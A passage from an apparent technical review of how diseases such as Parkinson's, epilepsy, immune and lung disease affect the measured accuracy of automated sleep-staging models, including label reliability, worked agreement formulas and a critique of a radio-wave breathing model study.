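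Devices that don't measure brain waves are also less accurate in people with REM sleep behaviour disorder. Across 292 patients with various sleep disorders, the wristband of Wulterkens and colleagues had an average kappa of 0.62. In REM parasomnias, the category that includes REM sleep behaviour disorder, kappa was 0.55 and accuracy was 72.3%. One plausible reason is that these patients kick and punch while asleep. Most people lie still in REM sleep, so a model learns to treat movement as a sign of waking. In non-REM parasomnias, such as sleepwalking, kappa was 0.69, higher than in patients without them. Age may explain part of both results, because kappa fell with age in this study, and sleepwalkers tend to be young while people with REM sleep behaviour disorder tend to be old.

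The severity of the disease also matters. *Automated sleep staging on reduced channels in children with epilepsy* reports that a brain-wave model exceeded typical agreement between human scorers in children without epilepsy and in those with well-controlled epilepsy, but describes drug-resistant epilepsy as a harder case.

### Immune disease

Immune diseases usually affect these signals indirectly. Painful joints wake people and make them change position. Inflammation can raise the resting heart rate, and steroids, a common treatment, can cause insomnia. Fatigue may lead to daytime naps and change how people sleep at night. *Wearables in rheumatology*, a German review, reports that more than half of patients with spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine and joints, have disturbed sleep. It also lists sleep apnea among the most common sleep disorders in rheumatic disease.

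Most of these routes lead to more time awake and more frequent stage changes, so they would lower accuracy mainly by changing the mix of sleep stages. Some immune diseases also affect the signal more directly. For example, rheumatoid arthritis can scar the lungs, and multiple sclerosis damages the nervous system.

Very few studies have measured how accurately models stage sleep in immune disease. Apart from the test of the radio-wave model, the closest is *Exploring the feasibility of modeling next-day fatigue and sleepiness* (2026), which compared three sleep trackers with polysomnography in people with neurodegenerative or immune-mediated inflammatory diseases. All three agreed with polysomnography less well than they had in earlier studies of healthy people. The authors suggest that algorithms trained on healthy sleepers may not work as well in patients. That is plausible, but the earlier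 studies used other laboratories and scorers, which could also explain the difference. The result also pools the two patient groups, so people with neurodegenerative diseases such as Parkinson's could account for most of the loss.

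## How disease changes the labels the model is marked against

When an expert mislabels an epoch, a model that staged it correctly is marked wrong. If a disease makes experts less reliable, the model's measured accuracy will therefore fall in patients with that disease, even if it stages their sleep as well as it does other patients' sleep. Neurodegenerative diseases such as Parkinson's are the clearest case, because they alter the brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone that the scoring rules depend on.

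### Rules without their landmarks

Scorers who stage an unclear epoch from its neighbours need a clear epoch to start from. For example, they can extend REM sleep backwards into epochs without eye movements, but only from a definite epoch of REM. In some people with Parkinson's disease, the eyes barely move in REM sleep or the chin muscle never goes slack, so no epoch in the night may meet the definition of REM sleep. Strøm and colleagues note that scorers sometimes cannot apply the rules strictly in such cases. They have to either record no REM sleep, which is probably wrong, or relax the definition.

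In *Scoring sleep in neurodegenerative diseases*, Montini, Iranzo and colleagues (2023) tried adding new sleep stages to the standard five when scoring nine patients with Parkinson's disease, dementia with Lewy bodies or multiple system atrophy. Two of the researchers scored each night independently, with new stages such as abnormal wake, REM sleep without rapid eye movements and poorly structured N2. All nine patients had "undifferentiated" non-REM sleep, and in five it was the most common stage of the night. The researchers had picked patients in whom the standard rules were hard to apply, so these results don't show how common the problem is. But for patients like these, a scorer who can use only the five standard stages has to give much of the night a label that doesn't fit.

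Sleep centres differ in how they stage sleep in patients with neurological disease. Specialists have published recommendations for staging REM sleep in REM sleep behaviour disorder, and modified criteria for neurodegenerative disease. Strøm and colleagues point out that such adaptations may make scoring more consistent within a centre but also create local practices. The same brain waves can then receive different labels at different hospitals.

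The choice of rules may affect how much a disease appears to disturb sleep. *Sleep in Alzheimer's disease*, a meta-analysis, compared studies that used the AASM manual with studies that used its 1968 predecessor. Under both sets of rules, patients slept less than people without the disease and had less deep and REM sleep, but the differences were larger in the AASM studies. Those studies may also have had different kinds of patients, so the rules may not be the only reason.

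Experts agree less about sleep stages when the scoring rules fit a patient's sleep badly. The kappa of about 0.61 that Strøm and colleagues cite for Parkinson's disease, against 0.76 in healthy adults, comes from a 2004 study of eight European laboratories, which predates the AASM manual. Part of the difference may therefore come from the older rules or the choice of laboratories. *Inter-rater reliability for identification of REM sleep in Parkinson's disease* (Bliwise, 2000) observed that nobody had demonstrated reliable sleep staging in such patients.

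Not every disorder has this effect. *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reported a kappa between three raters of 0.944 in normal sleepers, 0.969 in insomnia and 0.926 in mild sleep apnea. The insomnia figure comes from only 1,999 epochs, or about two nights, so the order of the three figures means little, but there is no sign that either condition made the labels much worse.

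### The ceiling that unreliable labels set

Take a model that only has to tell wake from sleep. Let m be the share of epochs that the model gets right and r the share that the scorer gets right, and suppose that their mistakes are unrelated. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the two labels match when both are right and when both are wrong:

observed agreement = m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − r)

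Suppose the model is right for 90% of patients (m = 0.90) and the labels are right for 95% (r = 0.95). Model and label are then both right in 85.5% of cases and both wrong in 0.5%, so they agree in 86%. If disease lowers r to 0.85, these figures become 76.5% and 1.5%, and agreement falls to 78%. Measured accuracy is 8 points lower in the patients with disease, although the model is right equally often in both groups.

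A perfect model would score r, the highest score possible unless the model shares the scorer's mistakes. Two human scorers agree less often than this because both make mistakes. If each is right in 85% of epochs, they agree in 74.5% (0.85² + 0.15²). *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* treats agreement between experts as the upper bound for software, but in this example a perfect model would exceed it by more than 10 points. A model can therefore exceed human agreement without copying anyone's mistakes.

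Kappa behaves similarly. If all stages are equally common and mistakes fall evenly across them, the kappa between two equally good scorers is the square of each scorer's kappa with the true stages. A model's maximum kappa is then the square root of the kappa between human scorers, which is √0.76, or 0.87, in healthy adults and √0.61, or 0.78, in Parkinson's disease. A model whose kappa with the true stages is 0.90 in both groups would score about 0.90 × 0.87, or 0.78, in healthy adults and 0.90 × 0.78, or 0.70, in patients. These figures are rough because real mistakes cluster in certain stages, but less reliable labels alone could plausibly lower a model's kappa by about 0.08 in Parkinson's disease.

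In principle, a researcher can reverse the first formula to recover the model's true accuracy:

m = (observed agreement + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

With observed agreement of 0.78, an r of 0.85 gives a corrected accuracy of 0.90. But nobody knows r exactly, and the corrected accuracy would be 0.85 if r were 0.90, or 0.97 if r were 0.80. Because the correction is so sensitive to r, it is useful for showing the range of possible accuracies, but not for arguing that a model with a disappointing result is actually accurate.

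### When the model repeats the scorer's mistakes

The assumption of unrelated mistakes is often false. Let c be the share of epochs that both the model and the scorer get wrong. Both are then right in m + r − 1 + c of epochs, so:

observed agreement = m + r − 1 + 2c

When m is 0.90, r is 0.85 and the mistakes are unrelated, c is 0.015 and observed agreement is 0.78, as before. If the scorer also makes every one of the model's mistakes, c is 0.10 and observed agreement rises to 0.95, above the true accuracy of both the model and the scorer. A model that reproduced this scorer's labels perfectly would score 100% but be right only 85% of the time.

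When the model and the scorer make the same mistakes, their agreement can hide a real gap in the model's accuracy between patient groups. Suppose that in the comparison group the model is 90% accurate, the scorer is 95% accurate, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 86% of epochs. In the disease group, the model is 80% accurate and the scorer 85%, but they make the same mistake in 10% of epochs, so they agree on 0.80 + 0.85 − 1 + 0.20, or 85%. Agreement falls by 1 point between the groups, although the model's accuracy falls by 10.

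The model and the scorer can make the same error for several reasons. The disease may mislead both, as when a slow waking rhythm makes an awake patient look drowsy. The model may have been trained on the same scorer's labels. Or the scorer may have seen a model's output while labelling. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, kappa between technicians was 0.35 when they worked without AI predictions and 0.77 when they could see them. Some of that rise may reflect better scoring, but technicians who follow the same suggestions will also agree on the suggestions' errors. A hospital that prepares its labels with one program and then uses them to test a similar one will probably overestimate the second program's accuracy.

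### A test in Parkinson's disease

These effects are hard to separate in real patients, as the study by Strøm and colleagues shows. Their model, U-Sleep, is a neural network that reads one brain-wave channel and one eye-movement channel. They trained it further on the research recordings, which came from 112 people with Parkinson's disease, 138 with REM sleep behaviour disorder and 89 with neither. This raised its average kappa from 0.66 to 0.74 at the research centres and from 0.60 to 0.64 at a separate Danish clinic.

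At the research centres, the training raised F1 for every sleep stage, including from 0.39 to 0.52 for N1 and from 0.80 to 0.87 for REM sleep. In people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, F1 for REM sleep reached 0.86, and the researchers detected no difference from the comparison group. This is much better than older programs, which missed a lot of these patients' REM sleep.

The figure of 0.74 comes from cross-validation. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on nine tenths of the people and tested it on the rest, so each person was staged by a model trained without their data. The training data still included other people's nights from the same centres, labelled according to the same local habits.

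The clinic was the only site where the retrained model did significantly worse in patients than in the comparison group (a median kappa of 0.59 to 0.65, against 0.75). But the clinic's comparison group was very different from those at the research centres. In this table, sleep efficiency is the share of time in bed that a person spends asleep.

| Group | People | Median age | Average AHI | Sleep efficiency |
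|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus, comparison | 15 | 70 | 20.8 | 73% |
| Aarhus, REM sleep behaviour disorder | 36 | 66.5 | 10.4 | 84% |
| Aarhus, Parkinson's | 83 | 65 | 14.7 | 77% |
| Cologne and Bonn, comparison | 74 | 62 | 13.5 | 83% |
| Cologne and Bonn, REM sleep behaviour disorder | 102 | 67 | 7.9 | 82% |
| Cologne and Bonn, Parkinson's | 29 | 69 | 7.5 | 83% |
| Danish clinic, comparison | 87 | 52 | 6.9 | 88% |
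| Danish clinic, REM sleep behaviour disorder | 36 | 65 | 13.4 | 81% |
| Danish clinic, Parkinson's | 81 | 67 | 10.9 | 77% |

In a regression on the research recordings that included both age and AHI, kappa fell by about 0.002 for each year of age and 0.002 for each breathing event per hour. At the clinic, the comparison group was 13 to 15 years younger than the patients and had 4.0 to 6.5 fewer events per hour. By a rough calculation, these differences account for about 0.04 of the 0.10 to 0.16 gap in kappa. At Aarhus, the same calculation predicts that kappa would be 0.02 to 0.03 lower in the comparison group than in the patients, which could hide a modest effect of disease, but Aarhus supplied only 15 of the 89 people. In Cologne and Bonn, the comparison group was younger but had more apnea, and the two effects roughly cancel.

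Age and apnea explain only part of the difference between the research centres and the clinic. Many of the research volunteers joined because of restless nights, which may explain some of the remaining difference. The clinic also had some patients with advanced Parkinson's disease, whereas the research patients were at an early or moderate stage.

The clinic's scoring could also contribute to the gap. Consistent use of different local rules is an unlikely cause, because further training on the clinic's own recordings didn't significantly improve the model in any group. Inconsistent scoring of the patients or truly ambiguous brain waves would each produce a gap that training can't close. The clinic's recordings have only one set of labels, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from the model.

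### Thirty-one recordings scored again

Strøm and colleagues obtained a second set of labels for 31 of the research recordings. The new scorer saw neither the model's stages nor the original labels. The researchers chose 21 of the recordings because kappa between the model and the original scorer was below 0.6, and chose the other ten from across the range 0.6 to 0.9.

| Average kappa | Original scorer and model | Original and new scorer | New scorer and model |
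|---|---|---|---|
| 21 low-agreement recordings | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 10 other recordings | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| All 31 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

In the 21 low-agreement recordings, the two humans agreed with each other no better than either agreed with the model. A researcher who had only the original labels might have blamed the model for the low kappa, although these recordings were also hard for humans to label.

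The researchers chose recordings with a kappa below 0.6, which complicates the comparison. Kappa can be that low because a night is hard to stage, or because the original scorer happened to score it badly. In the second case a new scorer will probably do better, so agreement with the model will tend to rise on rescoring even though the model hasn't changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, could easily account for the small rise from 0.52 to 0.55.

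Strøm and colleagues also attribute the drop in kappa from 0.75 to 0.65 in the other ten recordings to regression to the mean, but this is less convincing here. Regression to the mean would lower kappa in recordings where it started unusually high, and these ten started at an average of 0.75, about the same as all 339 recordings.

A more likely reason is that the model had learned the habits of the original scorer, who had labelled part of its training data. The results for deep sleep (N3) support this. In the ten recordings, the model's F1 for N3 was 0.81 against the original scorer but 0.54 against the new scorer, and F1 between the two scorers was 0.52.

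The researchers conclude that the model doesn't appear overfitted to the original scorer, because its average kappa over all 31 recordings was nearly the same with both scorers. But with the second scorer, kappa rose slightly in the 21 recordings chosen for low agreement and fell by more in the other ten. If those ten are typical, which is uncertain with so few, an outside expert's labels would have given a kappa about 0.10 lower than the 0.74 at the research centres, close to the 0.64 at the clinic.

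The researchers also tested the model on only the epochs where both humans agreed, and kappa was 0.74 over the 31 recordings. This restriction removes many doubtful labels, but also the hardest epochs. The humans disagreed on about a third of epochs in the low-agreement recordings and a quarter in the others, so the higher kappa comes from an easier test.

### Confidence as a warning

For each epoch, U-Sleep produces five numbers that add up to 1, one for each stage. The model chooses the stage with the largest number, and that number is its confidence. Strøm and colleagues found that a night's average confidence predicted the model's agreement with the human scorer, with kappa rising by 0.011 for each extra percentage point of confidence. Confidence alone explained 40% of the variation in kappa between nights, and a regression that combined it with basic facts such as age predicted kappa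 to within 0.052 on average.

A hospital could use this to pick out nights for an expert to check before anyone has labelled them. In two recordings, for example, kappa with the original scorer was only 0.26 and 0.32, although the model's confidence was 0.70 and 0.76. With the new scorer, kappa rose by 0.24 and 0.23, so the original labels were probably part of the reason for the low agreement. But confidence predicts agreement, not correctness. If a disease leads the model and the scorer to make the same mistake, confidence can be high even though both are wrong.

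The researchers also used the model's confidence to select REM sleep. To diagnose REM sleep behaviour disorder, doctors need to measure muscle activity during at least five minutes of REM sleep. Wake epochs that the model mistakes for REM would distort this measurement, so it makes sense to miss some REM sleep in exchange for fewer false epochs.

When the researchers accepted only REM epochs with a confidence above 0.8, precision rose from 85.3% to 95.6%, and 323 of 336 people still had at least five minutes of REM sleep. A threshold of 0.9 raised precision to 98%. They report a recall of 89% at the 0.8 threshold, but they treated REM epochs below it as unclassified and didn't count them, so the model probably keeps a smaller share of all REM sleep. The 13 people left with less than five minutes could be the ones with the most abnormal sleep, in whom a diagnosis matters most.

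### Five scorers for every night

A single pair of scorers is weak evidence of how reliable experts are in general. Dei Rossi and colleagues used two public data sets in which five experts had scored every recording, one with 25 healthy people and one with 55 people who had sleep apnea. Neither set was used to train their combined model. The table gives the average kappa with the experts' consensus.

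| Scorer | Healthy | Sleep apnea | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, average | 0.799 | 0.765 | 0.034 |
| Combined model | 0.889 | 0.854 | 0.035 |

On nights with apnea, the human experts lost almost exactly as much accuracy as the model did, so those nights were probably harder to stage, or the experts' consensus on them was less reliable. The results show no sign of a weakness specific to the model. The same comparison in Parkinson's disease would help to explain the gap at the Danish clinic, but these data sets include no group with neurodegenerative disease.

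The model also agreed better with the consensus than with any single expert. In healthy people, its kappa with individual experts ranged from 0.75 to 0.82. Given the ceiling, better agreement with the consensus is expected, because a majority vote cancels many individual mistakes and makes the reference labels more accurate.

However, the comparison between the humans and the model isn't quite fair. Dei Rossi and colleagues marked each expert against the other four, but marked the model against the four most reliable experts in the data set, so the model had a somewhat better reference than most of the humans did. This matters for the claim that the model outperforms them, but much less for the drop between healthy people and patients, because the procedure was the same in both groups.

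The combined model merges the outputs of several networks. A simple regression used the disagreement among those networks, and how evenly the merged output was spread over the stages, to predict which epochs the experts would disagree on. The regression's AUC was 0.82 in healthy people and 0.83 in people with apnea.

Agreement among networks is weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement among experts. In healthy people, the networks averaged 0.944 and the experts 0.894 on a measure where 1 means a scorer always agrees with the majority. The networks learned from the same recordings and labels, so they probably share many mistakes.

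### Telling label error from model error

The most direct design is to have several experts score both the disease group and the comparison group, without seeing the diagnosis, each other's labels or the model's output. The researcher can then report human agreement in each group next to the model's. If agreement drops much more for the model than for the humans in the disease group, the model is the likelier problem. If it drops about the same amount for both, the likelier problem is the night's recording or the labels. The main obstacle is time, because three experts taking one to three hours per recording would need 300 to 900 hours in total to score 100 people.

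A majority vote makes better use of those hours than a single expert's label. Suppose, as before, that a scorer is right in 95% of epochs in the comparison group and 85% in the disease group. If five such scorers make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right in 99.9% and 97.3% of epochs. A model that is 90% accurate in both groups would score 89.9% and 87.8% against the majority labels, so the false gap shrinks from 8 points to about 2. But voting can't remove a mistake that most scorers make, as when they take a slow waking rhythm for drowsiness.

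Training the scorers to agree has the same limitation. In *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations*, Kaneda, Ogaki and colleagues (2026) had four scorers from different institutions practise on shared recordings. The target was at least 85% agreement with a lead scorer in each stage, or 80% for a set of patients with suspected breathing disorders. When the scorers often disagreed on a recording, they discussed it with the lead scorer and scored it again, up to about four times.

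The resulting model had a kappa of 0.79, which the researchers describe as comparable to agreement between the human scorers. But they measured human agreement on 27 healthy people, and 25 of those recordings had also been used in the practice sessions, so the scorers may agree less on new nights. Consistent labels are easier for a model to learn, but they are more accurate only if the lead scorer is right, which is in doubt in neurodegenerative disease.

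Researchers can avoid the problem by testing the model against an outcome that doesn't depend on scorers' labels. For example, 73% to 90% of people with REM sleep behaviour disorder develop Parkinson's disease or a related condition within 12 to 14 years, according to figures cited by Strøm and colleagues. If one model's REM staging is better than another's at predicting who develops these conditions, that is evidence in favour of the first model.

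They also mention a study in which greater uncertainty in U-Sleep's sleep staging was associated with faster loss of motor function in early Parkinson's disease. A test against a single scorer would count much of that uncertainty as error, although it may reflect the disease. Outcome tests are slow, though, and they can show that staging is useful for one purpose without showing that each epoch is labelled correctly.

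### Sepsis in patients with kidney disease

Chronic disease can make a reference diagnosis less clear outside sleep medicine too. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. The 2016 international definition requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, which grades each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. A blood creatinine level of 2.0 to 3.4 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function, counts for two points. If a patient has no known organ disease, doctors may assume the score was zero before the infection.

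For example, a patient whose creatinine has been 2.5 for years might arrive at a hospital with mild pneumonia. If the hospital has the earlier blood tests, the score hasn't risen and the reference label is "no sepsis". If the hospital doesn't have them, the same patient is labelled as having sepsis.

A model that treats high creatinine as a warning sign will predict sepsis here, and the test will count that as correct because the label contains the same mistake. A better model that identified the kidney disease from other information in the record would be marked wrong. Searching for older blood tests would correct some of these labels. For the remaining patients, reviewers could check creatinine after the infection cleared, since it usually falls again if the kidney damage was new and stays high if it was chronic.

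## A radio-based sleep model tested in four disease groups

The radio-wave study by He and colleagues is one of the few that compare a sleep model's accuracy across several kinds of disease. The researchers asked whether doctors can trust the model in people with comorbidities, and whether some comorbidities affect its accuracy more than others. They concluded that it performs well in people with cardiovascular, respiratory, immune and neurological disease.

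### From radio reflections to sleep stages

The device is a radar that transmits radio waves at about a thousandth of the power of a home Wi-Fi router and picks up their reflections from the sleeper's body. It repeatedly sweeps its frequency, so by the time a reflection returns, the device is transmitting at a different frequency. The difference between the two frequencies increases with distance, so the device can use it to measure how far away the body is.

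Emerald, a commercial device from a company that two of the researchers co-founded, also works this way. *Using objective measures of physical activity, sleep, and breathing for disease profiling* (Boukhechba, Li and colleagues, 2026), a home study of autoimmune disease, reports that it sweeps from 5.4 to 7.2 GHz. A sweep that wide can separate objects about 8 cm apart, which is too coarse to follow breathing. But if the chest moves 5 mm, the wave's round trip changes by 10 mm, about a fifth of a wavelength. This shifts the phase of the reflected wave, and tracking the phase gives a curve that rises and falls with each breath.

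A neural network takes in the breathing curve for the whole night. Its first layers detect local patterns, the middle layers combine information from different parts of the night, and the last layers label each epoch as wake, light sleep, deep sleep or REM. Because the network has the whole night's curve, it may be able to compare each stretch with the patient's own usual breathing, which could help in lung disease.

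The model needs only breathing once trained, but its training also uses brain waves, through a technique called knowledge distillation. A second network, the teacher, stages sleep from brain waves. Training penalises the breathing network, the student, when its internal features or its stage probabilities differ from the teacher's. If the teacher gives an unclear epoch a 60% chance of light sleep and a 40% chance of deep sleep, the student learns from both probabilities.

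Because there were few Black participants, He and colleagues also retrained the last three layers with those participants weighted eight times as heavily as everyone else. They describe no similar weighting for people with a disease.

### The recordings and the overall result

The data cover 12,672 people and 17,676 nights, but only 880 people slept near the radio device, 849 patients at the Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH) sleep laboratory and 31 at a University of Massachusetts laboratory. For everyone else, the breathing signal came from belts worn around the chest or abdomen during polysomnography in four large US cohorts.

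Accuracy over the four stages averaged 80.5% on the radio recordings, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points between people, and 81.8% on the belt recordings. At MGH, where patients had both sensors on the same night, the model was 80.4% accurate with radio and 81.0% with the abdominal belt. Because the patients and labels were the same, this is good evidence that the radio device can replace a belt in a sleep laboratory.

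The model probably falls a few percentage points short of human agreement, since the experts in the study by Nikkonen and colleagues agreed on 83.7% of epochs with four stages. He and colleagues describe it as on par with human scorers, who agree on about 83% of epochs. The model's kappa of 0.681 at MGH is in the expected range, as the earlier model of Sun and colleagues, which used heartbeat as well as breathing, reached 0.600 with five stages and 0.762 with three.

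Diao (2026), in *Contactless Approach for Accurate Sleep Stage Detection Using the Sleepal AI Lamp*, used 1,022 overnight recordings to evaluate a similar device, a radar lamp that detects sleep stages from body movement as well as breathing.

### Gaps between ages, sexes and races

The study reports more about age, sex and race than about disease. This table gives accuracy on the MGH radio recordings.

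| Group | People | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 202 | 81.5% | 8.7 |
| 40 to 59 | 287 | 81.0% | 8.2 |
| 60 and over | 360 | 79.2% | 7.7 |
| Men | 480 | 80.4% | 7.9 |
| Women | 363 | 80.2% | 8.6 |
| Asian | 35 | 78.6% | 7.9 |
| Black | 64 | 79.0% | 8.3 |
| White | 639 | 80.7% | 8.1 |

He and colleagues call the gaps negligible. Their summary measure is the average absolute gap between pairs of groups, which is 1.54 points for age at MGH. The largest gap, between the youngest and oldest patients, is 2.3 points. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, is about 0.9 to 3.7, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy is lower in older patients, but they introduce their tests as showing that the gaps are not significant.

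The gap between White and Asian patients isn't significant, but its confidence interval is wide, from about −0.6 to 4.8 points, because there were only 35 Asian patients. Some reported p-values are puzzling. For the comparison between patients under 40 and those aged 40 to 59, the reported value is 0.10, but an ordinary t-test on the published figures gives about 0.5. The researchers may have used a different test.

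### Accuracy in the four disease groups

The disease results are averages over several data sets. He and colleagues revised the article in July 2024, and its figures differ from those in their May 2024 preprint.

| Group | Preprint | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 81% | 80% |
| Respiratory disease | 80% | 79% |
| Immune disease | 80% | 78% |
| Neurological disease | 79% | 78% |
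| All MGH patients, by radio | 81.6% | 80.4% |

The changes of 1 or 2 points are about as large as the differences between the disease groups. Revision also changed some demographic gaps. In the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA) cohort, the average age gap rose from 0.37 to 1.79 points. Small differences between groups therefore depend partly on the version of the analysis.

The main text gives no group sizes, standard deviations or significance tests for the disease results, and no average accuracy for everyone in the same data sets. If that average lies between the overall radio and belt figures (80.5% and 81.8%), the accuracy gap is roughly 0 to 2 points for cardiovascular disease, 1 to 3 for respiratory disease, and 2 to 4 for immune and neurological disease.

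Averaging over data sets can also confuse the effect of a disease with the effect of the sensors. He and colleagues attribute lower accuracy in some older data sets to noisier sensors, such as those used in the Sleep Heart Health Study from 1995 to 1998. Only some data sets include diagnoses, so if immune disease was recorded mainly in the data sets with noisier signals, average accuracy for patients with immune disease would be lower even if the disease had no effect on the model.

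Each disease group is compared with everyone in the data set, including its own members, which shrinks the accuracy gap most for common diseases. If overall accuracy were 81.8%, and half the participants had cardiovascular disease and 5% had neurological disease, the gap between people with and without the disease would be 3.6 points for cardiovascular disease and 4.0 for neurological disease. The cardiovascular group's apparent advantage would almost disappear. It is plausible that half the participants had cardiovascular disease if that group includes people with high blood pressure, because the participants' average age was 67.

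Patients can also belong to several groups, and without results for people who have only one of the diseases, the study can't show which disease lowers accuracy.

Age could explain part of every gap. If 80% of a disease group at MGH were 60 or over and the rest were 40 to 59, the expected accuracy based on age alone would be 79.6%, 0.8 points below the MGH average. The study adjusts for age when comparing sleep patterns between patients, but the disease accuracies in the main text are unadjusted.

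For MGH, He and colleagues also break the radio results down by individual condition, including heart failure, arrhythmia, heart attack, chronic lung disease, stroke and related disorders, dementia and rheumatoid arthritis. They report consistently high performance in all of them. Some of the categories are still broad. Parkinson's disease, for example, has no category of its own and presumably falls under "other neurological disorders". The names resemble the Charlson and Elixhauser categories, which suggests that the diagnoses came from hospital codes and share their weaknesses.

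### Does lung disease leave the model unharmed?

He and colleagues conclude that respiratory disease does not hamper the model, although breathing is its only input. An accuracy of 79% makes a large average drop in accuracy unlikely. The drop might well be small, because most lung disease doesn't affect the labels and the training data probably included many people with lung disease.

But the conclusion that the model is "not sensitive" to lung disease is too strong. Accuracy in the respiratory group was probably 1 to 3 points lower than overall, and the study did not define how large a loss would be acceptable. The strength of the evidence also depends on the group's size. If 60 of the 849 MGH patients had chronic lung disease and the observed gap was 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.7 to 3.7. With 300 patients in one of the larger cohorts, the margin of error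 would be about 1 point.

The article mentions COPD, bronchitis and emphysema, but not how badly these diseases affected the patients' breathing. If severe cases were rare, the model could fail on them without changing its average accuracy much.

The average could also hide errors in particular sleep stages, since COPD may affect breathing more in REM sleep than in other stages. The main text doesn't give accuracy for each sleep stage within each disease group. It also doesn't give staging accuracy by apnea severity, although the researchers built a second network that estimates the AHI from the same breathing signal. Results by severity would help because Sun and colleagues' breathing-belt model did worse in patients with severe apnea.

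### Where the neurological gap comes from

He and colleagues note that the gap is largest for neurological disease. They suggest the labels could be the cause, since neurological disorders affect the brain waves experts use to stage sleep. They suggest a similar explanation for the lower accuracy in older people.

The idea is plausible because unreliable labels lower a model's measured accuracy, but the researchers didn't test it. Testing it would have required a second expert to rescore recordings from patients with and without neurological disease.

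The immune result also weakens the explanation. Accuracy rounds to 78% in both the immune and neurological groups, so the difference is less than 1 point, yet most immune diseases don't directly alter brain waves. If something else lowered accuracy in immune disease, it could have done so in neurological disease too.

One candidate is breathing itself. Parkinson's disease can damage the parts of the brainstem that control breathing and weaken the breathing muscles, so it can cause an input shift in a model that takes breathing as its input. Some members of the same laboratory had already trained a model to recognise Parkinson's disease from a night's breathing. *Artificial intelligence-enabled detection and assessment of Parkinson’s disease using nocturnal breathing signals* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports that this model had an AUC of 0.89 on belt recordings and 0.85 on data from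 the Mayo Clinic, which supplied no training data.

This result makes it hard to assume that neurological disease affects only the labels, but it doesn't prove that the input shift causes staging errors. The Parkinson's model may partly detect disturbed sleep, which also shows up in breathing, and a model can detect a difference that doesn't make staging less accurate.

Immune disease can also change breathing. In the home study by Boukhechba and colleagues, people with lupus, an autoimmune disease, took 1.6 more breaths per minute than healthy participants, and their breathing rate varied more. People with Sjögren's disease, which is also autoimmune, showed no such difference. A group of patients with immune disease could therefore include some whose disease changes the model's input and others whose disease doesn't.

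A few patients with severe disease might account for the whole neurological gap. Yang and colleagues counted 13 people with Parkinson's disease among 2,630 at the second visit of the Sleep Heart Health Study, and 48 among 2,875 in the MrOS Sleep Study, a cohort of older men. The study by He and colleagues used both cohorts. If the neurological group had 600 people, including these 61, and the model lost 20 points in people with Parkinson's disease and none in the rest, the group's average would fall by about 2 points.

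Comparing the teacher network with the student is a simple first check on whether unreliable labels explain a loss of accuracy. The teacher uses brain waves and the student uses breathing, but both are scored against the same labels. If only the student lost accuracy in neurological disease, unreliable labels would be an unlikely cause. If both did, the labels could be at fault, but the teacher might also have misclassified altered brain waves. A second expert would then need to rescore the sleep recordings to separate the two explanations.

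### Which patients were new to the model

For most data sets, the researchers used cross-validation, training the model on three quarters of the people at a time and testing it on the rest. The training data therefore included other people from the same cohorts, as in the Parkinson's study by Strøm and colleagues.

He and colleagues also report an external test, on data sets that they held out of training, but their article is inconsistent about which ones these were:

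| Data set | People | Table of data sets | Methods text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESA | 2,021 | Held out | Used for training |
| University of Massachusetts | 31 | Used for training | Held out |
| MrOS | 2,875 | Held out | Held out |

The results section agrees with the methods text, so the table is more likely to be wrong. In that case, the only external test of the radio device included 31 people. Accuracy was an encouraging 84.1%, but the article doesn't report their age, sex or race, or give separate results by disease. If the table is right, there was no external test of the radio device.

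MrOS is the only data set that both accounts describe as held out. It is large, but all its participants were men aged 60 or over, and they wore breathing belts. The disease accuracies in the main text combine several data sets, so they don't show how accurate the model was for ill patients from a cohort it wasn't trained on.

Despite these gaps, the study shows that a model can stage sleep from breathing alone with about 80% accuracy in a varied group of sleep-clinic patients. It also provides reasonable evidence that accuracy does not fall much on average in any of the four broad disease groups. Any drop was far smaller than the one Bose and colleagues found in stroke patients, partly because He and colleagues tested their model mostly in the populations that supplied its training data.

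### Homes, obesity and the company behind the device

All the radio recordings in the study came from a sleep laboratory, where each patient slept alone. He and colleagues argue that the model should work equally well at home, because its performance depends only on the quality of the breathing signal, and earlier work recovered that signal accurately even from people who shared a bed. This is evidence that the sensor would work at home, but not that the whole system would. People may sleep differently there, and a change in the mix of sleep stages could alter the model's accuracy even with a perfect breathing signal.

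In *Can't touch this*, an editorial in the same journal, Yoo and Anafi (2024) praise the researchers for validating the model and sharing their code. They call for tests in homes and shared beds. They also want tests in people with some neuromuscular diseases and in people with severe obesity, whose breathing effort they have found harder to measure in clinical practice. The model could perform poorly in these patients without this showing in the average for any of the four disease groups.

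The device may need controlled conditions. In the home study by Boukhechba and colleagues, participants kept pets out of the bedroom and other people off their side of the bed. For the first 14 days, they also wore an ankle sensor, which helped match the radio signals to the right person. Under these conditions, the device recorded usable data on about 90% of nights.

The senior author, Dina Katabi, co-founded Emerald Innovations and owns part of it. Rumen Hristov, who installed the radio devices in the sleep laboratory, also owns part of the company. The article discloses these interests and states that they played no role in the study, which the US National Science Foundation funded. These interests are still a reason to want independent tests, especially since Katabi helped design the models, analyse the results and write the article. Other researchers could calculate many of the missing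 group sizes and confidence intervals, because the code is available under a use agreement and the four belt cohorts are publicly available.

The doctoral thesis *Contactless Sleep and Physiological Monitoring Using Artificial Intelligence and Radio Waves* (He, 2025) describes models that go beyond sleep stages to estimate blood oxygen, brain waves and a marker of inflammation from passive measurements or breathing. Each of these outputs would need its own test by disease group, because accurate sleep staging doesn't imply accurate blood oxygen estimates.

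### Comparing REM sleep between patients

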